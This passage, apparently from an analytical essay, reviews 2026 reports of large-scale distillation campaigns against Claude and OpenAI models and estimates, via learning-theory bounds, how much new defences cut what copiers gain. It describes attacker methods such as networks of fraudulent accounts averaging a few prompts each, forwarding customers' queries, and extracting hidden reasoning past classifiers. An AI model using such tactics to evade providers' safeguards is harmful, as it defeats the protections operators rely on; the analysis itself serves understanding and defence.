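In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

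By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven labs in China, and the numbers were much larger. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Anthropic says that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and that Alibaba used the results to train several versions of its Qwen models.

In the September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days, showed them Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. An attacker who does this doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because the queries come from the customers the copy will serve. The mismatch between the query distribution and the target distribution therefore largely disappears.

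OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a smaller operation that sought the reasoning OpenAI hides from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that on July 24 and 25 the company saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern, from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, published no technical evidence for this. The users averaged four prompts each, so no limit on individual accounts would have caught them, which is why both companies look for networks of linked accounts.

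Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, have endorsed the accusations. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Some of the advisory's details can't be right. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

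The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The earlier experiments on this contest between owner and attacker suggest that scattered, unrelated errors would achieve little. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports a warning from the Chinese side of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

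None of these reports measures how closely a copy matches the original model. A count of exchanges estimates n, the number of samples, but does not directly measure disagreement between the two models. It also does not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developer's own research.

If the alleged copy is public, the victim's owner could measure fidelity by sending the same new prompts to both models and comparing their answers. But two language models may agree because they learned from the same public text, so the owner would also need a comparison with similar models that hadn't learned from the victim. Even high agreement wouldn't establish which abilities had transferred, for the reasons seen in the mathematics experiment.

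### What cutting the data is worth

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that the company's new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more specific claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

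According to 许, the defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning, use classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and impose stricter limits on accounts that keep trying. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand cases. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

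Learning theory can translate a cut in data into a rise in error, under certain assumptions. Let the excess error be the amount by which a copy's error exceeds that of the best copy available in its class. The bounds given earlier make it shrink like 1/n when the class contains a perfect match for the victim, and like 1/√n when it needn't. The excess error then grows by these factors:

| Rate | 10 times fewer samples | 100 times fewer samples |
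|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 10 | 100 |
| 1/√n | 3.2 | 10 |

Suppose the best possible student fails 20% of tasks and a student trained on the full dataset fails 20.5%, an excess of half a percentage point. Cutting the data by 99% raises the trained student's failures to between 21.6% and 25% at the slower rate, and to between 25% and 70% at the faster rate. The slower rate is the more natural guess, because a student's model class rarely contains a perfect match for a frontier model. In that case, the cut increases the excess tenfold, but the excess may have been small to begin with.

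Both calculations assume that the copy's actual error follows the rate, but a bound is only an upper limit. If the bound rises tenfold, the error may not rise at all. Having less harvested data also does only limited harm to a student that starts out well trained, because even with none it keeps the ability it had at the start.

Neither rate applies if the original harvest was far larger than the attacker needed. A hundredfold cut to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would leave about 1.5 million, and the small mathematics student regained nearly all of its teacher's skill from 2,000 solutions. The comparison is loose because a frontier model has many more skills to copy. But Anthropic says that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026),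 an industry body's brief, notes that a student's ability depends on the computing power available to train it as well as on the number of outputs obtained. An attacker short of computing power may not have used the whole harvest.

The rates also assume that the remaining samples resemble the lost ones. Anthropic's defences target reasoning in particular, so an attacker may still collect plenty of answers and summaries. Training on these instead of the reasoning can raise the lowest error a student could reach with any amount of such data. The drop from 80.4% to 71.8% came from this kind of change in the training data. No formula in n can predict that drop, and more summaries might not make up for it.

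The remaining samples are probably not a random selection. If classifiers catch the most obvious requests for reasoning on hard problems, the attacker keeps the easy ones, and the loss is worse than if the same number of samples had been removed at random. The loss is milder if the attacker concentrates a smaller budget on the most useful prompts.

A low success rate per attempt also has to be weighed against the number of attempts. O'Shei reports that the success rate for extracting hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lower rate applied to real attempts, a million attempts would still yield 2,000 pieces of reasoning, although OpenAI would hope to ban the accounts long before then. O'Shei also objects that hiding the reasoning hurts honest users, who pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when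 an automated process is going wrong.

Finally, the victim may supply only part of the student's training data. If half came from Claude and half from elsewhere, cutting Claude's half by 99% leaves 50.5% of the total. If the two sources are equally useful, the excess error at the 1/√n rate grows by a factor of 1.4, compared with 10 if all the data had come from Claude. Martindale describes buying other people's conversations with a model as hard to prevent. Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar defences, because attackers can otherwise turn to models with weaker protection.
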